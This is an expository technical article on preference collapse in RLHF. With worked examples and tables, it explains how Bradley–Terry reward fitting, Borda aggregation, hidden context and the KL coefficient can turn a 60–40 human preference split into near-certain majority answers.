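# Preference collapse: how a single reward score turns divided human preferences into one answer

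## Background: from pairwise votes to a trained language model

Suppose 100 people read two answers to the same question, and 60 prefer answer A while 40 prefer answer B. A developer then uses their choices to train a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The trained model can end up giving answer A almost every time, rather than matching the 60–40 split in people's preferences.

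Preference collapse occurs when answers that a substantial minority prefers nearly disappear from a model's output. Jiancong Xiao, Weijie Su, Qi Long and four co-authors introduced the term in a 2024 paper, which the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* later published in a special issue on artificial intelligence. The University of Pennsylvania, where Xiao worked under Su and Long, described the problem as training that "often favors majority opinions and marginalizes minority viewpoints".

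The training method discussed here is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) places it within post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. Post-training also includes training the model to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can verify the result. RLHF handles qualities that no program can verify, such as style and tastes that are hard to quantify, and people tend to differ on these.

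### The policy

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far, and the software samples one, meaning it draws a token at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.36. For any prompt x, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible answers y, called its policy and usually written π(y | x).

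So a language model has no difficulty in principle with a divided public. A policy can put 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B, and of 100 users who ask the same question about 60 will then get A. A single user, who sees a single answer, cannot tell this policy from one that always gives A. The difference shows only over many draws. (A and B stand in here for whole texts. Real answers are too numerous to list, which causes trouble of its own.)

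### Demonstrations and comparisons

After its first stage of training, a language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives the example of the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it correctly continues with George W. Bush, but then goes on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

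The best-known recipe for turning such a model into an assistant is the one behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from the older model GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors. In the first of three steps, supervised fine-tuning, contractors wrote the answers they would want to see, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on a set of about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model usually serves as the reference model, and all later training keeps the policy close to it.

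In the second step, the contractors switched from writing answers to comparing answers written by models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain the switch by noting that people often find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, and that qualities such as tone or creativity have no single correct answer to imitate. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts and asked contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each. Every ranking produced between six and 36 pairwise comparisons.

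Two InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If every pair of answers split people 60–40, two people picked at random would agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. They would agree 73% of the time if every pair split people about 84–16. The typical InstructGPT comparison was therefore probably much less contested than the one in the opening example, although the average can come from a mixture of easy pairs and evenly divided ones. The figure also describes a few dozen hired people working from detailed instructions, and the public may well be more divided.

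### Fitting a score to the votes

The comparisons go into a reward model. This is a second network, often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer replaced, which reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward r. To learn from votes it needs some assumption about how rewards and votes hang together. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

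P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal rewards give A a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 in A's favour raises that to 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88%. The 60% in the opening example corresponds to a gap of 0.405, the natural logarithm of 60/40. Because the predictions depend only on the gap, adding ten points to both rewards changes none of them, and one answer's reward means nothing by itself.

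Fitting the reward model means looking for the rewards that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. In practice the training program minimizes the average, over all comparisons, of

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

For the same 100 votes, the average loss is 0.693 if the reward model gives A and B equal scores. With a gap of 0.405, the loss falls to 0.673, its minimum. With a gap of 2, it rises to 0.927, because the model assigns a low probability to B winning, yet B won 40 of the votes. A reward model that exaggerates the majority therefore has a higher loss than one that matches the split. With only two answers and plenty of votes, the fitted gap still represents the 60–40 split exactly.

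Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that fitting one score in this way treats voters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noisy readings of a single shared truth.

When there are more than two answers to choose from, the corresponding assumption is the Plackett–Luce model:

P(A is chosen) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C)) + …)

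The probability that people choose an answer is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Suppose answers A, B and C have rewards of 1.10, 0.69 and 0, whose exponentials are about 3, 2 and 1. People then choose A half of the time, B a third of the time and C a sixth of the time. If only A and B are available, people choose A 60% of the time, because under this model the 3 to 2 ratio between them does not depend on the other answers available. With two answers, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

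### Training the policy on the score

Nobody votes in the third step. Ouyang and colleagues took another 31,000 prompts, without any human labels, and had the policy answer them. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy so that high-scoring answers became more probable. The core of what the algorithm tries to maximize is

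average reward of the policy's answers − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference model and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved away from it:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), summed over all answers y.

For each answer, we divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the reference model and take the logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over the answers the new policy gives. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. If the reference model gives A and B equally often and the new policy gives them 60–40, the divergence is 0.6 · log 1.2 + 0.4 · log 0.8, or about 0.02. If the new policy always gives A, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69.

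A larger KL coefficient β penalizes the model more strongly for moving away from the reference model. Notation differs between papers. Halpern and colleagues put 1/β in front of the divergence, so a large β in their formulas means a weak penalty. Liu and colleagues write τ for the weight on the divergence.

Developers include the penalty mainly because the reward model was trained on votes about a limited range of texts and may be unreliable elsewhere. Without the penalty, the policy may find odd texts that score well for bad reasons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, mention a further benefit, which is that the penalty keeps the policy's output diverse and stops it from collapsing onto single high-reward answers. How far it does so depends on its strength. The reward term alone favours the highest-scoring answer, however small its lead, and nothing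 in the objective sets 60% as a target. The objective has an exact solution, in which the rewards, β and the reference model together determine how much of the 60–40 split survives.

Rafailov and colleagues used that solution to build a shorter route, direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. At the exact solution, an answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Bradley–Terry looks only at gaps between rewards, so the common term cancels. One can therefore write the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry loss where the rewards used to stand:

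loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(winner) / π_ref(winner)) − log(π(loser) / π_ref(loser)) ] )

DPO then trains the language model directly on the recorded votes, without a scoring network or sampling during training. DPO and the longer procedure have the same ideal solution if Bradley–Terry describes the votes correctly and the policy is flexible enough to reach it. With limited data and imperfect models, the results can differ, and Liu and colleagues cite work on when each method does better. But nothing in DPO's design prevents preference collapse. If the ideal solution gives a minority's answer little or no probability, DPO trains the model toward a policy that does the same.

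### Losing a minority and losing variety

Researchers have long complained that post-training makes models repetitive, and they often call this loss of variety mode collapse. It is easy to confuse with preference collapse, in which some people's preferences disappear from a model's answers, but either can happen without the other. A model might write a hundred differently worded essays for position A and none for B, so its output would be varied but would leave out the minority who prefer B. Another model might have only two stock replies, one for each position, and still represent both groups by giving them in a 60–40 split that matches people's preferences.

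A common measure of variety is the collision probability, the chance that two independent draws from a model give the same answer. If 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, a policy that gives the answers in those proportions has a collision probability of 0.52. A policy that reverses the proportions has the same collision probability. Measures of this kind depend only on how spread out the answers are, not on which people support which answer.

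A model's answers can also become less varied without any votes. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) report that supervised fine-tuning, which uses no comparisons, often narrows the range of meanings a model expresses. They attribute this to the example answers, which are much more uniform than the text used in the first training and which the model moves towards. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), a study of 13 models on 15 tasks, also found that the composition of the data mattered. It followed the open model family Olmo 3 through three parallel lines of post-training, and the same training method left different amounts of diversity depending on the data used earlier.

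Fine-tuning can also leave a model's answers too varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev and Fithian, 2026) compared models' collision probabilities with those of the people or synthetic sources the models were meant to imitate. Some models varied too little and others too much, depending on the model and the dataset. In every experiment, more data from the target brought the model's variation closer to the target's. These findings conflict with those of Springer and colleagues less than they seem to, because Springer and colleagues measured against the breadth of the first training, while Skobelev and Fithian measured against the source of the fine-tuning data. If the example answers are narrow, a model that copies them faithfully will match their source but lose some of the breadth of its first training.

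Low variety in a finished model is therefore weak evidence of preference collapse unless one also knows what the relevant people prefer. Low variety may also come from supervised fine-tuning, which produces the reference model. If fine-tuning has already made B rare, the penalty in the third step will keep the policy close to a model that seldom outputs B, whatever the 100 people later chose.

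## What a single reward score records about a divided population

With only two answers, the fitted rewards keep a 60–40 split as a gap of about 0.405, and they keep any other split short of unanimity in the same way. If a share p of people choose A, the fitted gap d = r(A) − r(B) is

d = log( p / (1 − p) ),

where the fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds on A.

Training arrives at this gap because the loss is lowest there. For a 60–40 split, the average loss is −0.6 · log σ(d) − 0.4 · log σ(−d), and its slope is σ(d) − 0.6. Widening the gap therefore lowers the loss while the predicted share, σ(d), is below 60% and raises it once the share is above 60%.

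| Votes for A | Odds on A | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 75% | 3 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 |
| 100% | infinite | no finite value |

So if a model trained on these rewards ends up giving only answer A, fitting the score need not be what removed B.

### Losing the split with only two answers

In the last row of the table, all 100 people choose A. The slope is then σ(d) − 1, which is negative at every gap, so a wider gap always fits better and no best fit exists. In practice, training stops at some point or the developer adds a penalty on large rewards. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared rewards. For the same unanimous votes, the gap stops at about 3.9 with λ = 0.01, which corresponds to 98% choosing A, and at about 5.8 with λ = 0.001, which corresponds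 to 99.7%.

Unanimous records are also the norm. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that each answer in a typical training set is compared just once, so the record for any pair is 1–0. They contrast this with public leaderboards that rank chatbots by the same formula, where 130 models shared 1.7 million votes. A reward model can learn a 60–40 split only by generalizing. It gives similar texts similar scores, so the conflicting 1–0 records of many similar pairs average out. The model therefore arrives at the 60% in the opening example only if it groups the right comparisons together.

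Some developers deliberately discard the proportions. Halpern and colleagues note that many pipelines take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model. A 60–40 split is then recorded the same way as a 95–5 split, and in both cases fitting pushes the gap between the two responses' scores towards infinity.

Rescaling the rewards also distorts the implied share. Doubling both rewards leaves A ahead of B but raises A's implied share from 60% to 69%, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 98%. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, since its purpose is to identify good ones, and they propose replacing the Bradley–Terry model with an ordinary classifier. That is reasonable for a developer who wants the single best answer, but it doesn't help one who wants a 60–40 policy, because A ranks above B whether its share is 51% or 99%.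 The reward gap of 0.405 for a 60% share also depends on the Bradley–Terry model's logistic curve σ. If the variation between voters follows a standard normal distribution instead, the gap is 0.25.

### More than two answers: the Borda theorem

Three answers form three pairs, each with its own preference share, but they have only two independent reward gaps, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two. Nine answers, the most that InstructGPT's contractors ranked at once, have 36 shares and eight independent gaps. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the exact condition under which rewards can reproduce every share. It must be possible to assign each answer a positive number so that the odds between any two answers equal the ratio of their numbers. If people prefer A to B at odds of 1.5 to 1 and B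 to C at 2 to 1, they must then prefer A to C at the product of those odds, 3 to 1, which is a 75% share.

If the shares meet this condition, the fit recovers all of them, given enough data. Otherwise, it gives the rewards whose predicted shares are closest to the real ones, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over pairs and weighted by how often people compare each pair.

This compromise exactly preserves each answer's average preference share against the other candidates, called its Borda score after the eighteenth-century voting theorist Jean-Charles de Borda. An unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by this score. The proof assumes that people compare every pair equally often, that each answer may take any reward, and that a finite best fit exists. P(y ≻ z) denotes the share of people who prefer y to z.

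1. Raising r(y) changes the loss on the pair y, z with slope σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z). This is the two-answer slope from above, with P(y ≻ z) in place of 0.6.
2. At the best fit, no change to r(y) alone can lower the loss, so these slopes sum to zero over all other answers z. Hence Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y ≻ z). Dividing both sides by the number of other answers shows that y's average predicted share equals its Borda score.
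3. Now take two answers with r(y) > r(w). Against any third answer, y has the higher predicted share, because σ is an increasing function. Against each other, y has a predicted share above one half and w has one below it. So y's average predicted share is higher, and by step 2 its Borda score is higher too.
4. If r(y) = r(w), the same comparison gives equal Borda scores. The two orderings are therefore identical.

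Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 2 to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Siththaranjan and colleagues brought the theorem to RLHF and showed that it still holds with their penalty on large rewards.

The result depends on the loss function. *Differential Voting* (2026) constructs differentiable losses that approximate other voting rules. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) treats training losses in general as voting rules that developers choose, often without noticing.

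### The majority's favourite can lose

Suppose 55% of people rank A over B over C, and 45% rank B over C over A. A has a first-choice share of 55% and is the Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each other answer. But its Borda score, the average of its vote shares against each other answer, is only 0.55. B scores 0.725 because it gets 45% against A and 100% against C. C scores 0.225, with 45% against A and 0% against B.

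Solving the equations of step 2 with A's reward fixed at 0 gives rewards of about 0.53 for B and about −0.99 for C, so B ranks highest.

| Comparison | Actual share for the first answer | Share the fitted rewards imply |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, and the first reverses the majority's preference. The errors cancel for each answer, so A's predicted share is 18 points too low against B and 18 points too high against C. Reward learning reliably favors the majority's answer when there are two answers, but it can fail to do so when there are three.

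The outcome does not depend on the majority being thin. If a fraction p of people hold the first ranking and the rest hold the second, A's Borda score is p and B's is 1 − p/2, so B leads until p reaches two thirds. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has an instance with five people and three colours, in which three put blue first and Borda picks red. The paper calls this counterintuitive. There is something to be said for red, though, since all five people rank it first or second and two rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as rewarding broad acceptability, and they report the standard complaint that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones. (Other voting rules treat the three-answer example differently.)

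B's lead is harder to defend because it comes from beating C so thoroughly, and C is nobody's first choice. If answers are drawn at random for comparison and C makes up less than a tenth of the draws, A comes first instead. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, checked how often this kind of dependence could matter, using rewards estimated from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option entered a comparison could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. Collecting more data of the same kind would not fix this. Near-duplicate answers are one common cause of such imbalances in how often options are compared.

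Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward score changes the top answer from B to A. Each answer's share of the vote in a pair becomes 0 or 1, so its average becomes the fraction of its contests that it wins, and ranking answers this way is the Copeland rule. A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none. This puts the majority's favourite first, but the scores no longer reflect how close the votes were.

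*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if only one person labels each comparison. Each recorded share is then 0 or 1. But the "majority" on a pair is presumably that one person, and a person drawn at random from the example would choose B over A 45% of the time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues observe that Borda scores also give voters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 55% who favour A claimed to prefer C to B, B's score would fall to 0.45 and A would win with 0.55.

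All of this assumes that each answer's reward can be set independently, but a real reward model computes every reward from the same parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features of the text. It proves that minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss can then rank one answer below another even when every voter prefers the first. This cannot happen under Borda, so the Borda result describes an ideal fit, and real ones may do worse.

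### Consistent individuals, inconsistent group

The voters in the three-answer example never waver, but the Bradley–Terry model can also fail for a group whose members do, even when it describes each of them perfectly. Suppose each person in half of a population chooses A over B 75% of the time, B over C 75% of the time and A over C 90% of the time. The odds are 3, 3 and 9, which fit the model because it requires the third to be the product of the first two. Everyone in the other half has no preference and splits every pair evenly. Across the whole population, A beats B 62.5% of the time, B beats C 62.5% of the time and A beats C 70% of the time. A single set of rewards that matched the first two shares would put the third at 73.5%.

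Shirali and colleagues prove that a mixture of Bradley–Terry voters need not be a Bradley–Terry voter. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to such a mixture can therefore be misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. The error is small in this case but grows with the differences between groups, and the three-answer example is close to the extreme.

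When some people care more than others, the answer with the highest score can also differ from the one with the highest average reward. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of people strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and one third slightly prefer medium length. Long and short summaries each average a reward of 1.33, against 1 for medium ones. Yet medium summaries win about 50.3% of their comparisons and the others each win about 49.8%, so a Bradley–Terry fit ranks medium first.

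### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but does not reach the reward model as input, and they treat divided populations as one case of it. The voter's identity is hidden context when developers pool votes anonymously. Lapses of attention are also hidden context, as are the instructions voters followed if a dataset mixes votes cast under different instructions. Formally, an answer a has a utility u(a, z) that depends on a hidden variable z. For any given z, the person picks the answer with the higher utility, and the recorded share for a is the fraction of cases in which the person picks a.

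In their motivating example, a chatbot advises American high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The information matters a great deal to the poorer minority. But votes record only which answer each student prefers, not how strongly, so the majority's mild irritation outweighs the minority's need, and training makes the chatbot leave the information out.

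No algorithm can recover the intensity of people's preferences from such votes alone. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone, while B is worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the other half. The vote is 50–50, and B is better on average. Now suppose B is worth 1 to one half and −3 to the other. The vote is still 50–50, but A is better on average. Any method that uses only the comparisons must return the same ranking in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if the hidden part of the utility varies independently across answers with the same distribution, the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average utility, under mild conditions on that distribution. The two rankings can differ when some answers divide people more than others do, which is where one would expect preference collapse to matter.

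### Predicting a spread of scores

Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, replaces the single score with a probability distribution over scores. In one version the network puts out a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and the probability that A beats B is

Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the other version the network spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores. Training in both cases maximizes the probability of the recorded votes, as before. The spread is meant to capture hidden context, so unlike uncertainty from a small sample it should remain however much data there is.

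The ten-score version can represent the three-answer example exactly. It can put A at the top of the scale with probability 0.55 and at the bottom with probability 0.45, and place B and C between those extremes, with B just above C. A then beats each of them 55% of the time, and B always beats C. The vote shares do not determine how far up the scale B and C belong, so they do not determine whether A or B has the higher mean. With only two answers, the votes cannot determine anything that the extra numbers add.

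Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a dataset from Anthropic in which people had chosen the more helpful answer in one half and the more harmless one in the other. When the halves are mixed, the criterion becomes hidden context. But the prompts in the harmlessness half were mostly attempts to provoke bad behaviour, which revealed the criterion, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 as a reward model.

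Hidden context was measured with r², the fraction of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers' means. In the normal-distribution version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the mixture. In the ten-score version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The mixture had the lowest r² in both versions, but 0.53 was the value for the mixture in the first and for the harmlessness data alone in the second. So r² can be used to compare datasets, but no fixed threshold shows that a dataset is mixed.

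The second test used 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into harmful output. A reward model failed on a pair if it scored the harmful answer higher.

| Reward model | Jailbreak failures | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, mixed data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
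| Normal spread, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal spread, low quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, low quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last four rows use the mixed data. Predicting a spread did not help by itself, and ranking answers by their means made the failures more common than with a single score. The improvement came from ranking answers by their 0.01 quantile, the score that an answer exceeds 99% of the time. An answer that is helpful by one criterion and harmful by the other has a wide spread, so its 0.01 quantile is low.

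Using a low quantile is a sensible way to avoid harm, but it does not represent a minority. In the three-answer example it would put A last, because 45% of A's distribution sits at the bottom of the scale. Reinforcement learning needs one number per answer, so somebody still has to reduce the spread to a single number, and each way of doing so favours different people. In a talk titled *Preference Learning in Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell described the method's main use as detection, with high variance prompting developers to go back to their data and find out what the votes were about.

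## How reward maximization and the KL coefficient turn 60–40 into near certainty

A minority's answer can disappear even when the reward model is accurate. In the simplest case, there are two answers and plenty of votes, and the fitted reward gap of 0.405 represents the 60–40 split exactly. The loss then happens in the third step of training, when the policy learns to produce answers that get high rewards.

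### Maximizing reward alone

Leave the KL penalty out for now, and let q be the probability that the policy gives answer A. The policy's average reward is

q · r(A) + (1 − q) · r(B) = r(B) + 0.405 · q.

This increases linearly with q. Giving one more user in a hundred A instead of B always adds the same amount, whether A already goes to ten users or to 99. The best q is therefore 1.

The policy that maximizes reward depends only on the sign of the reward gap, not its size. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a 51–49 split. The reward gap is only 0.04, but the policy still gives the slightly more popular answer every time. If two of the 51 people in the majority change their minds, the gap becomes −0.04 and the policy gives the other answer every time.

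The same holds for any number of answers, because a weighted average is highest when all the weight is on the highest value. In the three-answer example, B has the highest fitted reward, so a policy that maximizes reward alone would always give B, which only 45% of people rank first.

The argument rests on four premises:

1. The reward model scores A above B, by however little.
2. The objective contains nothing except the average reward.
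3. The policy can take the form of any probability distribution over the answers.
4. Training finds the best policy.

Xiao and colleagues present the last two premises as working hypotheses. They do not assume that the reward model misrepresents people, and they stress that the bias they describe would remain even if the reward model were perfect. Their explanation is therefore separate from the complaint that one score cannot describe a divided population, though both can be true of the same model.

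If A and B have exactly equal rewards, every q gives the same expected reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the objective then gives no reason either to keep both answers or to drop one. Adding the KL penalty resolves this because each reward function then has a single best policy.

### The exact optimum under a penalty

With the penalty, training maximizes

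J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The best policy follows in four steps.

1. Write out the divergence and collect everything under one sum. This gives J(π) = β · Σ π(y) · log( π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / π(y) ).
2. The products π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1. Call their total Z, and divide each of them by Z to get a proper probability distribution, π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.
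3. Put π* into the sum. The objective becomes J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).
4. Z does not depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and equals zero only if π and π* are identical, so π* is the one best policy.

Step 3 also covers networks that cannot represent π* exactly. As Dymetman notes, maximizing the objective brings such a network as close to π* as it can get, measured by the KL divergence. Penalized training therefore fits the network to a fixed target distribution, which we can compare with the votes.

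With two answers, the exponential of the reward gap equals the odds in the vote, p/(1 − p), where p is A's preference share. The target's odds are then

π*(A) / π*(B) = ( π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ) · ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β).

The KL coefficient enters as an exponent. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, state the same result as a proposition, in which an answer's probability is proportional to its reference probability times p^(1/β). If the reference model gives A and B equally often, the first factor is 1 and A's probability depends only on the vote and β:

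| β | 51–49 vote | 60–40 vote | 80–20 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.1% | 51% | 53% |
| 1 | 51% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 69% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 98.3% | 99.9999% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 99.97% | over 99.9999% |

At β = 1 the policy reproduces every split. At β = 0.1 it raises the odds to the tenth power, so a 60–40 split goes from odds of 1.5 to 1 to about 58 to 1, and the 40% who prefer B see their answer once in 59 replies. At β = 0.05 they see it about once in 3,300. Closer votes stay divided at lower values of β. With β = 0.1, a 51–49 vote produces a 60–40 policy, but a 61–39 vote produces a 99–1 policy.

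A strong penalty has the opposite effect. At β = 10, the policy stays so close to an even reference model that it is more evenly divided than the voters. Skobelev and Fithian therefore don't claim that penalized training always concentrates answers more than people do, since that depends on the rewards, the reference model and the people used for comparison. They also give two reasons why a trained model's collision probability may differ from its target population's. The first is error from limited data or imperfect training, which can shrink. The second is the distance between π* and the population, which remains however much data the developer collects. For the 60–40 vote at β = 0.1 with an even reference model, π* has a collision probability of 0.97, compared with 0.52 for the voters.

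Adding more options does not weaken the effect. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey question about the best way to reduce income inequality, on which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and the other three options get 20%, 15% and 10%. If the rewards reproduce those shares under Plackett–Luce and the reference model gives all four options equal probability, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 chooses the minimum wage 99.996% of the time.

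When the reward model has distorted the vote, the exponent enlarges the distortion. Halpern and colleagues warn that errors that look minor in the rewards can shift a lot of probability once a policy is optimized against those rewards. In the three-answer example, B's fitted reward is about 0.53 higher than A's. With an even reference and β = 0.1, B gets 99.5% of the probability, even though 55% of people prefer A to B.

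### What the reference model adds

Real reference models are not even. Taking logarithms of the odds gives the form that GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use for their analysis:

log( π*(A) / π*(B) ) = log( π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ) + ( r(A) − r(B) ) / β.

Z has cancelled, so one can compare any two answers without knowing about the others. The reference model and the vote each contribute one term, and β scales only the vote's term. The next table keeps the 60–40 vote and varies how often the reference model gives A and B.

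| β | Reference 10–90 | Reference 50–50 | Reference 60–40 | Reference 90–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.4% | 51% | 61% | 90.4% |
| 1 | 14% | 60% | 69% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 69% | 77% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 46% | 88% | 92% | 98.6% |
| 0.1 | 86.5% | 98.3% | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| 0.05 | 99.7% | 99.97% | 99.98% | 99.997% |

In the first column, β = 1 leaves the majority's answer at 14%. In the 60–40 column, the reference model already matches the voters, but training on their votes at β = 1 raises the majority's answer to 69%, because the formula multiplies the reference odds by the vote odds and so counts the same preference twice. Only an infinitely strong penalty, which amounts to no training, would keep the majority's answer at 60%.

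Setting the target's odds equal to the vote's odds gives the β that would match the vote exactly:

β = d / ( d − log( π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ) ),

where d is the reward gap. For an even reference this is 1. For the 10–90 reference it is about 0.156. If the reference model gives A more than 60% of the time, the formula returns a negative number, so no positive β works. The 90–10 reference falls into this group, since any training on the votes moves A further up from 90%.

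The right β also depends on the vote. With the same 10–90 reference, matching an 80–20 vote for A requires β ≈ 0.39. Developers choose one β for a whole training run with tens of thousands of prompts, and both the votes and the reference probabilities vary from prompt to prompt. Unless the reference is even on every prompt, no single β makes the policy match the preference shares on all of them.

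GX-Chen and colleagues also use their formula to show that two answers become equally probable when the reward advantage of one equals β times the other's advantage in log reference probability. They check this on a small simulated problem with two good answers, one with reward 0.75 and log reference probability −4.05, the other with reward 1 and log reference probability −5.95. By this condition, the more probable answer should change at β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.13, and in the simulation it changes between 0.15 and 0.10. For the 60–40 vote and the 10–90 reference, the change comes at β ≈ 0.18. The policy mostly gives B above that value and mostly A below it, so a small change in β near 0.18 can reverse which group the model favours.

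The second result is that when two answers have equal rewards, the policy keeps the reference model's ratio between them, because their reward difference is zero and β drops out. If people are split 50–50 and the reference model gives the answers 90–10, the ideal policy also gives them 90–10 at every β, however many accurate votes are used in training.

When answers tie in reward, the ideal optimum preserves the reference model's variety, but Dymetman argues that a real network may not. He compares two policies over five answers, three of them valid, with a reward of 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. The first policy nearly reproduces the reference model's proportions among the valid answers but gives an invalid answer 7% of the time. The second gives a single valid answer 88% of the time and an invalid one only 2% of the time. When β is small enough, the second policy scores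 higher on the objective. Training therefore favors narrower output when a network cannot eliminate errors any other way.

### The reference model or a small β?

Xiao et al. and Slocum et al. both blame the KL penalty, but for different faults. Xiao et al. focus on β = 1, where the trained policy would match human preferences exactly if the reference model gave both answers equal probability. They attribute the remaining bias to the reference model. In their main example of preference collapse, an extreme case, the reference model puts nearly all its probability on one of two answers, and the trained policy does the same however people's preferences are split.

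To see how common this is, they generated two answers to each prompt in a test set and computed the relative probability of the two under their reference models, based on Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B. For most pairs it was close to 0 or 1. The preferences implied by the reward model were spread much more widely. They suspect that length explains much of this, because a text's probability is a product over its tokens. If each token has a probability of about 0.5, an answer that is ten tokens longer is about a thousand times less probable. When A is the longer answer, matching a 60–40 vote would require β ≈ 0.055, and when A is the shorter one no β works. (These figures compare two particular texts. A position that people can express in many ways has a total probability that no single text reveals.)

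Slocum and colleagues concentrate on small β. In their main example, an 80–20 vote becomes a 99.9999% probability of the majority answer at β = 0.1. They assume, without saying so, that the reference model gives both answers equal probability, so the increase comes entirely from the exponent 1/β.

The two accounts fit together once one splits the divergence into its parts:

−β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · (entropy of π) + β · (average of log π_ref(y) over the policy's answers).

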